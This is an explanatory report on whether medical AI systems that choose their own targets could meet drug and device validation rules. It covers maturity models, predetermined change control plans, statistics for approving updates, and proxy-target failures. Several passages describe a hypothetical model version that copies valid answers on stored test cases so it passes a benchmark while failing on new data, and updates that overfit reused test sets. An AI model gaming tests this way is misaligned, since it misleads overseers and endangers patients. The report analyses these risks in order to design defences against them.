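# Self-directed AI in regulated medicine, compared with automatic control in aviation, chemical plants and railways

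## What would it mean for a medical AI system to choose its own targets?

A self-directed medical AI system would choose its own targets and put its own updates into use without prior human approval. A target (or objective) is the quantity a system tries to maximize, minimize or keep close to a set value, such as the grams of antibody from a production run or the gap between a patient's blood glucose and a healthy level. In ordinary automation, people set the targets, even for aircraft autopilots, chemical plant controllers and driverless metros, which run for long stretches without anyone touching them. Whether a system that sets its own targets could satisfy the rules that protect patients, and whether those older industries offer useful lessons, depends first on what "autonomous" means.

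"Self-directed" covers three separate powers. A system acts without approval when its output takes effect before a person has agreed to it. It learns in use when it changes its own parameters (the internal numbers that turn an input into an output) as new data come in. It chooses its own target when it, rather than its makers or operators, determines what counts as a better result. A system can have one of these powers without the others. For example, a thermostat acts without approval but never learns, while a model that retrains itself every night may only give advice.

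### What the rules take for granted

A company that wants to use software to make or deliver a treatment first writes down the software's intended use, which covers its purpose, users and conditions of use. It then validates the software by assembling documented evidence that it does what the intended use requires. Every later change goes through change control, a procedure for describing, assessing, testing and approving a change before it takes effect. In drug factories, these steps are part of good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making medicines consistently and to the required quality. The industry calls the wider family of good-practice rules "GxP".

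In machine learning, developers have to express the intended use in numbers early on. *Applying GAMP® Concepts to Machine Learning* (Staib, Williams and Wyn, 2023) describes performance metrics that compare a model's output with what its makers expect. These metrics drive the model's training, tuning and evaluation, so people have normally picked the target before there is a model to validate.

*Annex 22*, a draft European annex on AI in drug manufacture, follows the same routine. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S) and the European Commission consulted on it in 2025. The draft makes an expert in the manufacturing process responsible for describing the model's intended use, including common and rare variations in its input data. The company approves that description and the criteria for passing before acceptance testing starts. The criteria must require the model to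 perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Once the model is in use, any change to the model, the surrounding system or the physical objects it takes as input requires a documented decision on whether to retest.

The consultant Sachin Bhandari illustrates why conditions of use matter in *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, published in Pharmaceutical Online. A client had an AI tool that graded deviations (departures from approved procedure) by risk. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products. At a packaging site, it did not find the words it relied on, such as "sterile", and graded every event medium or low. Staff approved each result because it looked reasonable by itself, and the error became apparent only when someone compared several months of results. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone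 uses the tool at a site not included in its training data.

A locked (or static) model keeps the same parameters while in use, though people may replace it with a new version. An adaptive (or dynamic) model changes its own parameters as it takes in new data. Data scientists use "validation data set" to mean data for comparing candidate models during development, which is different from validation in the regulatory sense. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for makers of AI-enabled medical devices, calls such data "tuning data" instead.

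### One bioreactor, four controllers

Many antibody drugs come from mammalian cells grown in tanks called bioreactors. The temperature in the tank affects both how fast the cells grow and how much antibody they release.

The simplest controller holds a temperature. People enter a set point S, say 37 °C, a sensor reads the actual temperature T, and the controller adds or removes heat to bring T closer to S. This is called closed-loop control because the system measures a result and adjusts its own action in response. It acts all day without anyone approving each action. It does not learn, and people supply both S and the aim of staying close to it.

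A more capable controller works out S for itself. Engineers give it a model f(T; θ) that predicts the yield of antibody at temperature T, where θ stands for parameters fitted to past batches, and they give it an allowed range, say 33 to 37 °C. The controller then sets

S = the value of T between 33 and 37 °C that makes f(T; θ) largest.

The system has chosen only a set point. Its target is yield, which the engineers fixed when they decided what f would measure. The range is a constraint, a limit the system must respect whatever its target.

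The controller could also retrain while still aiming to maximise yield. After each batch, it would compare the predicted yield with the actual yield, adjust θ to reduce the error, and put the new version into use at once. The same sensor readings could then lead to one temperature in March and another in June, and evidence that the company gathered on the March parameters wouldn't automatically cover the June ones.

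The self-directed version replaces f itself. It might maximise the share of antibody molecules that come out correctly formed, the number of batches per year, or some weighted mixture, and then search for the temperature that suits the new aim. Suppose one run gives 5.0 grams per litre with 4% of the antibody clumped together, and another gives 4.5 grams with 1% clumped. The system would favour the first run if its target were yield and the second if its target were purity. Comparing the predicted yield with the tank's actual yield can show that θ is wrong, but no reading from the tank can show that yield was the wrong thing to maximise, because that depends on what the antibody is for.

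These controllers are listed in order for convenience, and a system need not pass through each stage to reach the next. For example, a planning program with frozen parameters could read the batch records before each run and decide what to optimise, so it would choose targets without changing any of its parameters. Human approval of each action also doesn't guarantee that a human sets the target. If the system's aim moved from yield to speed, each temperature change it suggested might still look sensible, and an operator could approve them all.

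An insulin pump for a person with diabetes can be built in the same versions. In the simplest, a sensor reads glucose and the controller adjusts the flow of insulin to hold a level that a clinician entered. A more capable controller picks the level itself, within limits, to maximise the hours per day that glucose spends in a healthy range. An adaptive controller also revises its estimate of how strongly the patient responds to insulin. A self-directed controller might choose a different goal, such as avoiding dangerous lows even if glucose spends fewer hours in range, or disturbing the patient with fewer alarms, and dose accordingly. The pump leaves less time for checking than the bioreactor does, because a factory can test a batch and destroy it before any patient receives it, but nobody can take back insulin that is already under the skin.

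### How the drug industry graded AI in 2022

The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), a professional body with more than 22,000 members, has the most developed scheme for grading such systems in drug manufacture. The scheme began with a working group from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. *AI Maturity Model for GxP Application* (Erdmann, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2022) uses two scales to sort AI systems by how much validation each needs. "Control design" grades who checks the system's outputs, so it roughly tracks the power to act. "Autonomy", confusingly, grades how the model changes over time, so most of its levels track the power to learn.

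| Stage | Control design | Autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (none) | Fixed algorithm, no machine learning |
| 1 | Runs beside the normal process without influencing it | Locked; people retrain it |
| 2 | Runs the process, but an operator must approve | Locked; the system signals that retraining is due and people do it |
| 3 | Runs the process, and an operator can revise the result | Retraining is automatic, with a manual check |
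| 4 | Runs and controls itself | Learns independently towards a quantified goal |
| 5 | Runs and corrects itself | Learns without a clear metric and determines its own strategy |

The retraining bioreactor controller fits autonomy stage 4 almost exactly. At this stage, the goal may be one variable or several, with a clearly measurable metric. Erdmann and colleagues give an example from production, the yield and selectivity of certain reactions.

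Stage 5 comes closest to choosing a target but doesn't quite reach it. A system at this stage learns from its input data alone, assesses its own competence and strategy, and can express both in a form that people understand. The example is a translation program that learns from its users' corrections. If a user starts correcting it in another language, the program will in the long run translate into that language. Its task changes without anyone ordering it to, but the program is arguably still doing what its makers built it to do, which is to match the corrections. Assessing a strategy means judging a way to reach a target, and lacking a clear metric is different from choosing one. A bioreactor controller that dropped yield in favour of purity would have a clear metric, so it would fit poorly at stage 5, and the definition of stage 4 doesn't specify who sets the goal.

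The two scales form a grid, which the working group divided into six validation levels. The group also described six steps a company might take to move a system through the grid, and the bioreactor illustrates them clearly.

The company first runs a temperature model beside the existing process and shows operators suggestions that nobody has to follow. This is level I, which requires no validation, although the group warns that people who see advice for long enough may start using it to justify their decisions. In the second step, which is level III, a locked model chooses the temperature and a person checks every output. (Level II is for AI without machine learning, which a company can validate like any other software.) The company must now justify its choice of model, verify the training data, check the trained model's quality, monitor the inputs and define how it will retrain the model.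 In the third step, people stop checking every output, though they may still do spot checks. Level III still applies because the model is still locked.

With more experience, the company lets the system signal when it needs retraining, for instance because a new nutrient supply has shifted the input data. This puts the system at level IV, which adds monitoring of the model's quality in operation and validation of the human side, such as how operators use their power to override. The fifth step automates more of the retraining, but a person still verifies each new version before it goes live, and the level stays at IV. In the last step, control stage 4, the system monitors its own inputs and outputs, and it stops and calls an operator if the inputs fall clearly outside a defined range. This is level V, which requires periodic retests on a defined set of test data, proof that the self-checking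 works, and sampling of the results. The company can also move a system back down if it discovers new risks.

The worked example ends there, one level below the top. In 2022 there was no validation concept for Level VI, which covers autonomous learning, though the group expected strategies for controlling continuously learning systems "in the near future". The group also knew of no system in pharmaceutical production at control stage 4 or 5, so even the last step of its example had no known precedent in practice.

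### What the 2025 guide changed

ISPE (2025) followed with a 290-page guide to AI in its GAMP series on computerised systems. The guide renamed the 2022 model's control design scale "autonomy" and its autonomy scale "adaptiveness". As a result, "autonomy stage 4" means a system that learns by itself in the 2022 model, but one that may not learn at all in the 2025 guide.

Stockton, Staib and Heitmann, who led the work on the guide, restate the new autonomy scale in *The Role of Humans in the AI Age* (2026). At stage 1, the AI runs in parallel and makes no decisions. At stage 2, a person actively decides on every output. At stage 3, the AI decides, but a user can control and correct it. At stage 4, the system controls itself and alerts a person when data or outputs leave the specified range. At stage 5, it also corrects itself. These stages are lightly edited from the old control stages, and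 all five describe control over decisions.

Stockton and colleagues place radiology image analysis at stage 2, since a radiologist makes the final assessment. They put automated visual inspection at stage 4, but describe no particular installation. These inspection systems look for cracks, particles and wrong fill levels in finished injectable products, and machine learning can help them distinguish true defects from optical effects. *Dynamic AI-Enabled Computerized Systems for GMP Usage* (Müller, Keine and colleagues, 2026) also cites visual inspection as a case where the industry has already applied higher levels of autonomy. So stage 4, which appeared to have no systems in 2022, probably has some now. These systems have gained the power to act, but they can do so with a locked model and a definition of "defect" that people wrote.

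Learning is still graded separately from autonomy. Müller and colleagues, drawing on an appendix to the guide, describe adaptiveness as a system's ability to update and so improve itself automatically, and they report that high adaptiveness is less common in practice than high autonomy. Neither they nor Stockton and colleagues mention a grade for who chooses the target.

The guide partly supplies the missing validation concept. In Bioprocess Online's *New ISPE Framework Targets Uncertainty In Pharma's AI Deployment*, two of the guide's leaders explain that it covers systems which learn in operation and may deploy new versions automatically, and that such systems need thorough control of model changes and criteria for stopping. Müller and colleagues describe a control strategy made up of robust data management, tests aimed at the learning behaviour itself, human oversight, and clear triggers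 for aborting the learning. A company might set numerical limits within which the model may evolve, monitor its performance indicators, and switch to a stable, non-learning model when the system goes out of specification. It would also review many versions together, since a run of small changes can add up to a large one.

That is a usable outline for a controller that retrains towards yield, because every version can be judged by its yield. Müller and colleagues do consider learning without a target variable, and suggest checking how far each version's outputs shift from those of earlier versions. Such a check can detect a change, but it doesn't show whether the change is an improvement or a deterioration until somebody has defined "better".

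Their own case study also stops short of level VI. It concerns a production line for plastic prefilled syringes, where a set of models recommends machine settings as raw materials vary and moulds wear down. The designers chose adaptiveness stage 3 from installation onwards, while the advice was still non-binding, so the system learned before it had any power to act. In the next phase, a person accepts or declines each recommendation. After that, at level V, an updated model becomes a candidate for live use only if the process is within specification and the model's quality indicators have improved. They leave adaptiveness stage 4 and level VI, with a fully closed loop for retraining, to further investigation.

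By mid-2026, ISPE's contributors had proposed controls for self-updating systems but had no worked example at level VI. The case study also shows that a system need only learn on its own towards a goal that people have quantified to reach level VI. A system that chooses its own goal would either share that level or fall outside the scale.

### Whose objectives?

Official definitions of AI differ on whether humans must define a system's objectives. The FDA guidance defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses the same phrase in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. The draft European annex instead uses "explicit or implicit objectives", as does the definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD)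 that Müller and colleagues adopt. The European wording covers objectives that nobody stated, including any that a model picked up from its training data, and does not specify who sets them.

Read literally, the US definition of AI excludes a system that sets its own objectives, but this would not exempt the system from regulation. Under US law, the first question is whether software is a medical device. The definition of AI only determines whether the FDA's recommendations for AI-enabled devices apply to it. A self-directed insulin controller would still be a device, but it would not be covered by those recommendations, which are non-binding and which the FDA reissued in August 2025.

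The literal reading is also open to challenge, since an objective can usually be traced back to some person. Suppose engineers instruct a controller to do what is best for the patient, and the controller chooses to minimise episodes of low glucose. Humans defined the broad instruction, but the controller chose the measure that the pump minimises. The definitions don't specify which of the two to look at, and this matters because nobody can run an acceptance test on "what is best for the patient" until it has been turned into a measure.

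The FAA roadmap treats AI as an algorithm or computer, never as a human, and holds the system designer and AI developer responsible for meeting requirements. On this view, a system that "chooses" a target has only computed one, and its designer and developer are responsible for the result.

The PIC/S draft's definition could cover a self-directed system, but another provision would exclude most versions by barring models that keep learning in use from critical manufacturing applications. That bar wouldn't apply to a locked model that chooses targets, such as the frozen planner that picks a new aim before each run. The requirement for a specific intended use would restrict such a model, because the company has to describe the model's tasks in detail and fix the metrics and pass marks before testing begins. A planner that passed its test on yield and then switched to purity would be doing a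 job that nobody had described or tested. The company could describe and test both aims in advance, but then the planner would only be choosing between aims that people had set.

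## What must be proved about a medical product, and does the proof survive a change of target?

Evidence about a medical product always concerns a stated purpose. When a system replaces its target, as when the bioreactor controller switches from yield to purity, its old test results remain true but don't show whether it meets the new target. The strongest reply is that a company could validate the procedure by which a system tests and adopts changes, instead of validating each version. Statisticians have worked out much of what this would take, and their methods can cover a system that keeps changing how it works, as long as people have fixed what counts as an acceptable result.

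### From purpose to proof

Stating the intended use, setting acceptance criteria (the results that count as a pass), testing and controlling changes count as proof only if the company follows that order and tests on data not used in development. A company that set its criteria after seeing the results could pass almost anything, and a model trained on the test cases could score well by memorizing them.

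US law judges a medical device's safety and effectiveness for a particular use. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the FDA considers the device's intended users and conditions of use, weighs the probable benefit against the probable injury, and relies only on valid scientific evidence. The U.S. Code (2010) defines a device's effectiveness as "the effect it purports or is represented to have" under the conditions in its labelling, so no device counts as effective in general. For devices that reach the market through a premarket notification, the Code of Federal Regulations requires a new notification when the maker significantly changes the intended use.

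Efficacy, safety and product quality need different kinds of evidence. Efficacy (called "effectiveness" in device law) means that the product has its claimed benefit in the intended patients. The best evidence is usually a randomised controlled trial, which assigns patients by chance to the product or to usual care and compares an outcome chosen in advance. For software that only informs doctors, regulators may accept evidence of accuracy. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) gives the example of ContaCT, which looks for blocked large arteries in brain scans. Measured against neuroradiologists' readings, it found 87% of blockages (its sensitivity) and correctly passed 89% of clear scans (its specificity).

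Safety is whether the harms are acceptable given the benefit. The evidence is mostly counts of injuries and failures, and a trial big enough to show a benefit may be far too small to detect a rare harm. Product quality is whether each batch or device matches its specification, such as a limit on clumped antibody. Companies show this by testing samples and showing that the process gives consistent results. A perfectly made tablet may do nothing for the disease, and an effective antibody may come from a contaminated batch, so proving effectiveness, safety or quality does not prove the other two.

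### What happens to the evidence when the target changes

A bioequivalence study tests whether a drug product, often a generic, delivers its active substance to the body as a reference product does. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) describes a common form in which healthy volunteers take both products in successive periods and an analyst estimates the ratio of average exposure to the drug. The product passes if the 90% confidence interval, a range of ratios compatible with the data, lies entirely between 0.80 and 1.25. Regulators set those limits in advance, along with a rule for widening them when a drug's effects on exposure vary a lot.

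Suppose an AI system that analyses such studies decides that the lower limit should be 0.75 instead of 0.80. A product with a true ratio of 0.78, previously a failure, now counts as a success. Every earlier estimate of how often the system wrongly passed a product was based on the old limit and doesn't apply to the new one. The company could rerun the old data against the new limit, but it would first need a reason to believe that the new limit protects patients, and the old studies weren't designed to provide that.

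In clinical software, a new target can also change which patients the system selects. Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, while looking for a cheaper way to test updates. They proposed reusing data from patients in an old trial if both the old and the new model would have flagged them as high-risk. The new trial then mostly recruits patients whom only the new model flags.

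Three models ranked the same 130,712 mammograms, and each flagged its top 5%. The newest model, Mirai, predicts cancer risk. An older model with the same prediction target flagged 46.6% of the mammograms that Mirai flagged. A third model, trained to predict radiologists' ratings of breast density, flagged only 2.5% of them. Two models that each picked 5% at random would share about 5% of their picks, so the change of target left less overlap than chance would. The comparison is fairly well controlled because the models came from one team and one data set, though they also differed in design.

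The overlap determines how many patient records a new trial can reuse. Nercessian and colleagues simulated a trial that offers extra MRI scans to women flagged by Mirai and counts advanced cancers over three years. It needs 20,392 women. After a completed trial of the older cancer-risk model, researchers could reuse 9,503 records. By the same formula, a completed trial of the density model would supply only about 510. Records from either trial count only if the population, treatment and outcome definition have stayed the same. A system that changed its target outcome would break the last condition, unless the old trial had also recorded the new outcome.

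Some evidence remains valid when the target changes. If engineers have shown that a bioreactor's heater cannot push the temperature above 37 °C whatever the controller commands, that limit still holds when the controller switches from yield to purity. Evidence of a glucose sensor's accuracy also still applies after a change of target. But evidence about components and constraints can't show that the new target benefits anyone.

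### Validating the procedure instead of the version

*Data over dialogue* (2025) uses the term "the update problem" for the regulator's dilemma of whether to authorise only the version of an algorithm that it examined or to authorise an algorithm that may change. Authorising one version keeps the proof simple. Carvalho (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, explains that a device that changes itself no longer matches the state that the maker tested and the regulator approved.

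Alternatively, a regulator can approve in advance how a device may change. It does this by authorising a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists the permitted changes and how the maker will test each one. According to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024), the device may then adapt as long as it follows the described procedure and still meets predefined specifications. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) points out that current guidance doesn't specify how to quantify safety and effectiveness over time, so the statistical part of such a procedure is still unsettled.

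A validated procedure would have to reject bad updates throughout the system's life, however the system generates them. It would need enough test cases for each update, a limit on the errors that accumulate across updates, a safeguard against gradual decline in performance, and a way to keep the system from fitting itself to the test cases.

### How many cases an update needs

Suppose a system fails at an unknown rate p, and testers run n independent cases without a single failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

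(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, testers therefore need about 3,000 cases without a failure. If one case fails, they need about 4,700 in total, and if two fail, about 6,300. Even a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, would get through 3,000 cases without a failure only 22% of the time.

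A system that updates every week and needs fresh cases each time would use 52 × 3,000 = 156,000 cases a year. The cases would have to be independent, so 3,000 glucose readings from one patient wouldn't qualify. A bioreactor that finishes a batch every two weeks would take 115 years to produce 3,000 batches. Engineers can often learn more from each batch by measuring how close it came to the limit instead of recording only pass or fail, but that requires assumptions about how the measurements vary.

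A lack of time can limit testing as much as a lack of cases. Feng and colleagues describe a blood test for early cancer whose developer checks its predictions against diagnoses made within 30 months. An algorithm updated weekly would go through about 130 versions before the first patients' results were complete. Doctors may also act on the test's output, which changes what happens to the patient and can make it impossible to observe whether the prediction was right.

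Repeated testing adds another problem. A test at the 95% level lets an unacceptable update through up to 5% of the time. If a system proposes G unacceptable updates and each has an independent chance η of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − η)ᴳ.

With η = 0.05 and G = 52, this chance is about 93%. That figure assumes that every update in the year is unacceptable, but with only ten bad updates the chance is still 40%. The simplest correction divides the 5% among the 52 tests, so that each bad update has less than a 0.1% chance of passing. Each update then needs about 6,900 clean cases, and the year's total rises to about 361,000.

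### Bio-creep

A non-inferiority test checks that a new version is not worse than a reference by more than a set margin. If each approved version becomes the reference for the next, small losses can add up. For example, a detector that finds 90% of tumours and loses 1.5 percentage points in each of five updates ends at 82.5%, though every update was within a 2-point margin. Drug researchers named this gradual decline "bio-creep". Feng and colleagues argue that software is more prone to it than drugs are, because manufacturers can change software quickly and cheaply.

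The study simulated six policies for approving updates to a diagnostic model. An update was acceptable if neither its sensitivity nor its specificity was more than 5 percentage points below the reference and at least one was higher. A "bad approval" was the approval of a version that was unacceptable compared with at least one previously approved version. This definition covers both sudden drops in performance and bio-creep, a gradual decline over successive updates.

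Two of the policies limit bad approvals. The Bad Approval Count policy (BAC) caps the expected number of bad approvals within a moving time window. Each candidate must pass a test against every earlier approved version, starting with the oldest. Each round of testing uses part of an error budget, and that part is restored once the round leaves the window. The Bad Approval and Benchmark Ratios policy (BABR) instead caps bad approvals relative to the number of "benchmarks", which are versions shown to be superior to the previous benchmark. A manufacturer that delivers real improvements is therefore allowed more bad approvals.

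The table shows sensitivity in per cent, averaged over 50 runs. For the first two simulations, the figure is the sensitivity of the last approved version, and for the other two it is the average over the whole period. Specificity followed a similar pattern.

| Policy | Approves an update if it | Steady decline | Rise, then ups and downs | Retraining on growing data | Large improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
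| Blind | exists | not reported | 71.1 | 92.2 | 79.0 |
| Reset | is acceptable against the latest version | 71.5 | 80.1 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| Baseline | is acceptable against the first version | 77.9 | 74.9 | 84.5 | 77.9 |
| BAC | passes against all approved versions, within an error cap | 77.8 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 75.3 |
| BABR | does the same, with credit for proven improvements | 77.7 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 75.7 |
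| Fixed | never | 78.8 | 69.7 | 57.4 | 68.2 |

In the first simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on either sensitivity or specificity and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating each time. Under Reset, both measures fell from about 79% to about 72%. Baseline resisted this decline but did badly when models first improved and then fluctuated, because it kept comparing them with a poor original model. BAC and BABR avoided both problems but were slower to adopt good updates, which lowered average performance by a few points in the last two simulations.

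These guarantees hold only if the data keep the same distribution throughout, a limitation that *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes and addresses. When Feng and colleagues made the ranking of the models change over time, the final version under BAC had a sensitivity of about 63%, compared with 77% for the original model left alone. They also assumed that the intended use stays constant, and they left out software that treats patients, so their results don't cover a self-adjusting insulin pump. They doubted that a fully automatic policy could control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggested that experts could do a thorough review every couple of years, with an automatic policy approving updates in between.

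### Why one test set wears out

BAC and BABR test each candidate on newly collected data, which brings back the burden of collecting fresh cases. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's PCCP guidance calls for sequestered test data, meaning data that developers keep apart from training. Sequestration helps, but using the same test set for every update still leaks information. Developers learn something about the test cases from every score or verdict, and if they keep the versions that pass, they will gradually fit those particular cases. Sun, Zeng and Wang describe an extreme example, a version that copies a valid analysis on every stored test case and passes the product on all other data. It would pass the benchmark but be wrong every time on new data where the product should fail.

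The problem arises even with a single update if developers choose it from many candidates, because the best candidate's score is partly luck. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, checked how often an update that looked better on validation data failed to beat the old model on data held back from the start. Across five collections of tasks, 12.5% to 25.6% of the updates that passed a simple "accept any gain" rule failed to beat it. Among updates that gained half a percentage point or less, 38% to 64% failed.

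The BRIDGE method splits the data into three parts, picks the best candidate on two of them, tests it on the third, and then rotates the parts. It accepts an update only if a conservative estimate of the gain exceeds a minimum. On 12 clinical tasks, the share of false improvements fell from 20% to zero. The clinical evidence is limited, since the tasks came from only six sources and the reduction was not statistically clear when the analysis treated each source as one unit. The method also evaluates one update at a time, which leaves open what happens when a long series of updates uses the same data.

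In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) examine a different mistake, releasing an update because testing found no significant harm. The smaller the test, the easier this rule is to pass. They simulated an update that was slightly worse than allowed in one of 32 groups of cases, with 512 test cases per group. The "no detected harm" rule released it in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for a rule requiring positive evidence of acceptable performance in every group.

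The strict approach that provides this protection rejected every update in an experiment on real images of digits, because there was too little data. A company whose update fails can't adjust it and try again on the same cases. It needs new data, or a plan for repeated testing that it fixed beforehand. The guarantee assumes independent cases from each group, and it doesn't cover groups that nobody defined or later changes in the data.

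*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents REUSE, a method that allows many rounds of testing on one test set. REUSE tells the system which candidate passed, if any, but withholds scores and individual answers. The test set can then influence later candidates only through past decisions, and a statistician can count every possible sequence of those decisions. Suppose a system proposes eight candidates per round and is in round 10 with two earlier approvals. Those approvals could have fallen in 36 pairs of rounds, with 64 combinations of winners, which gives 2,304 possible histories and 18,432 possible comparisons in the current round. REUSE divides its total allowed error over all of these comparisons, so candidates face a stricter test as the search goes on.

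In 30 runs of a forest-cover classification task, each lasting 200 rounds, a common search method that reused 2,000 test cases made false approvals 20.7% of the time. REUSE made none, and its final system was about as good as the best alternative. The proof assumes that the test set is a random sample of the cases the system will be used on, that it was not used in development, and that only the decisions are disclosed. It also assumes a fixed scoring rule, because "improvement" would mean something different in each round if the system could change the rule.

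### Validating the procedure, and what has to stay fixed

Sun, Zeng and Wang come closest to validating a procedure for the whole life of a system. Their method, continual validation, applies to AI systems that analyse data and reach a verdict, such as whether two drug products are bioequivalent. People or the system may propose any update, including a new decision rule. The validator freezes the proposed version, simulates new studies of products that are not bioequivalent, and counts how often the version wrongly passes them. It deploys the version only if the upper bound on that error rate is low enough in every scenario.

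The method handles repeated testing by giving each successive update a smaller share of a lifetime error budget, so the total stays within the budget however many updates follow. In the published setting, the first update is allowed a 0.24% chance of passing wrongly and the 52nd less than one in a million. The number of simulated studies needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of updates, and a computer can generate as many fresh studies as the test requires, which a hospital can't do with patients.

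In each of 20 runs, an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, proposed ten updates to a bioequivalence analyst. The target was an error rate, the share of non-equivalent products passed, of no more than 5%. Without validation, the error rate reached 9.8%. With a fixed benchmark, the system deployed a version above 5% in a fifth of the runs. Under continual validation, the error rate never exceeded 4.5% in the tested scenarios, and the final versions had 82% of the ability to recognise equivalent products that an ideal choice of updates would have given. In 24 of 690 scenarios outside the validation set, however, the error rate exceeded 5%, reaching 5.8% at most.

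The guarantee requires that real studies resemble the simulated ones, that the system cannot tell them apart, and that its memory stays frozen between validated versions. These conditions are hard to meet in clinical use, where somebody would have to simulate patients instead of well-understood drug studies. Measuring the live system is also difficult. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes a US Navy prototype of a self-updating image classifier. The researchers could not measure its accuracy on live data directly, so they used confidence-like scores as a proxy. They tested it only on images of digits, and retraining didn't help when the images changed quickly.

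Even with all these conditions met, the bioequivalence analyst chose its methods but not its target. It could rewrite its decision rules, but the limits of 0.80 and 1.25 and the 5% error rate were set externally. The validator could classify a result as an error because those values were fixed.

To validate a procedure for choosing targets, a company would need a similar fixed standard for a good target. It would need many test cases with known acceptable targets, and evidence that patients do better when the system pursues the targets it picks. But a standard precise enough to test against would be the real target, and the system would only be choosing means to it, much as a controller picks a temperature to maximise yield. If the system could also rewrite the standard, the company would have nothing fixed to test the system's choices against.

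Medical licensing suggests a possible solution. Doctors choose treatment goals with their patients, but nobody validates each goal or writes down a complete standard for choosing one. Examiners instead judge candidates on sample cases. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, explores a similar approach for devices that use generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content). *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes this approach as benchmark tests of knowledge and safe behaviour, followed by confirmation in clinical conditions. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA is exploring it because such devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test them all.

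A company could adapt this to targets by asking a panel of clinicians to judge the goals a system chose in sample cases. If the panel accepted all of 3,000 independent choices, the rate of choices that panel would find unacceptable in cases of that kind would probably be below 1 in 1,000. The panel's judgement would then be the fixed standard, and the system could not be allowed to replace the panel.

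The FDA paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it doesn't specify where the standard should come from. Lenz objects that it doesn't discuss how manufacturers should derive the design requirements on which acceptance criteria depend, and argues that this question should come before the choice of tests. The FDA does ask in the paper how to evaluate an AI system that supervises another. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of each update that an AI judge selects under an authorised PCCP.

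## Can a system be trusted to choose a good target?

A panel of clinicians could judge the goals a system picks, as long as its members agree on what makes a goal good. Whether a goal is good depends partly on values, such as how much quality of life counts against survival, or purity against yield in the bioreactor. It also depends partly on facts, because somebody has to find the measurement that best tracks the outcome people care about. Software could well be better than people at finding that measurement, but data alone can't determine how much each outcome is worth.

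Suppose that out of 100 patients, 80 survive with treatment A and 78 with treatment B, but 20 of A's survivors have severe lasting disabilities, compared with 8 of B's. Count a good recovery as 1, a death as 0 and survival with severe disability as w. Then A scores 60 + 20w and B scores 70 + 8w, so A is better only if w is above about 0.83. More data would make the counts more accurate, but w has to come from somebody's view of what life with the disability is worth, and two patients may disagree about that.

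### Health cost as a stand-in for health need

People often choose a proxy measure, something easy to measure that they think stands for what matters. The best-known failure of such a measure in medicine involves programmes that give extra help to patients with complex needs. Health systems often select these patients with software that predicts future health care costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

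Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) compared the scores from one widely used algorithm of this kind with how ill the patients were at one academic medical centre. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, probably because Black patients had less access to care, so the algorithm gave them lower scores. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports that correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

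Ordinary testing would probably have missed this error, which was in the choice of target. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have cleared the model, because cost is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm that was fairer and more accurate, so this was largely a mistake of fact that better evidence could fix. But choosing the target also involved a value judgement. An insurer that wanted to cut spending would have good reason to predict cost, and no data set could show that the programme ought to serve the sickest patients instead.

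A system free to choose its own target might have detected that cost is a poor measure of illness. But it might also have chosen a measure with the same flaw, such as recorded diagnoses. These depend on access to care too, since people who rarely see a doctor have fewer illnesses on file.

### Why a system might choose better than people do

Sepsis is life-threatening organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. In its most severe form, septic shock, blood pressure stays dangerously low. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, doctors traditionally aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, first giving intravenous fluids and then vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The paper adds that a single target for all patients increasingly looks inappropriate.

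Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) note in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that randomised trials had found no difference in mortality between different blood pressure targets. They also cite evidence that improving short-term measures, such as blood pressure, urine output or oxygenation, can worsen long-term survival. They think patients probably need individual targets, which may change over time.

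There is a good argument for giving software some say in choosing the target. Doctors use the same round number for everyone, and they can't work out from their own experience which of dozens of measurements best predicts survival for each kind of patient. A program with tens of thousands of patient records might be able to work this out.

### The AI Clinician

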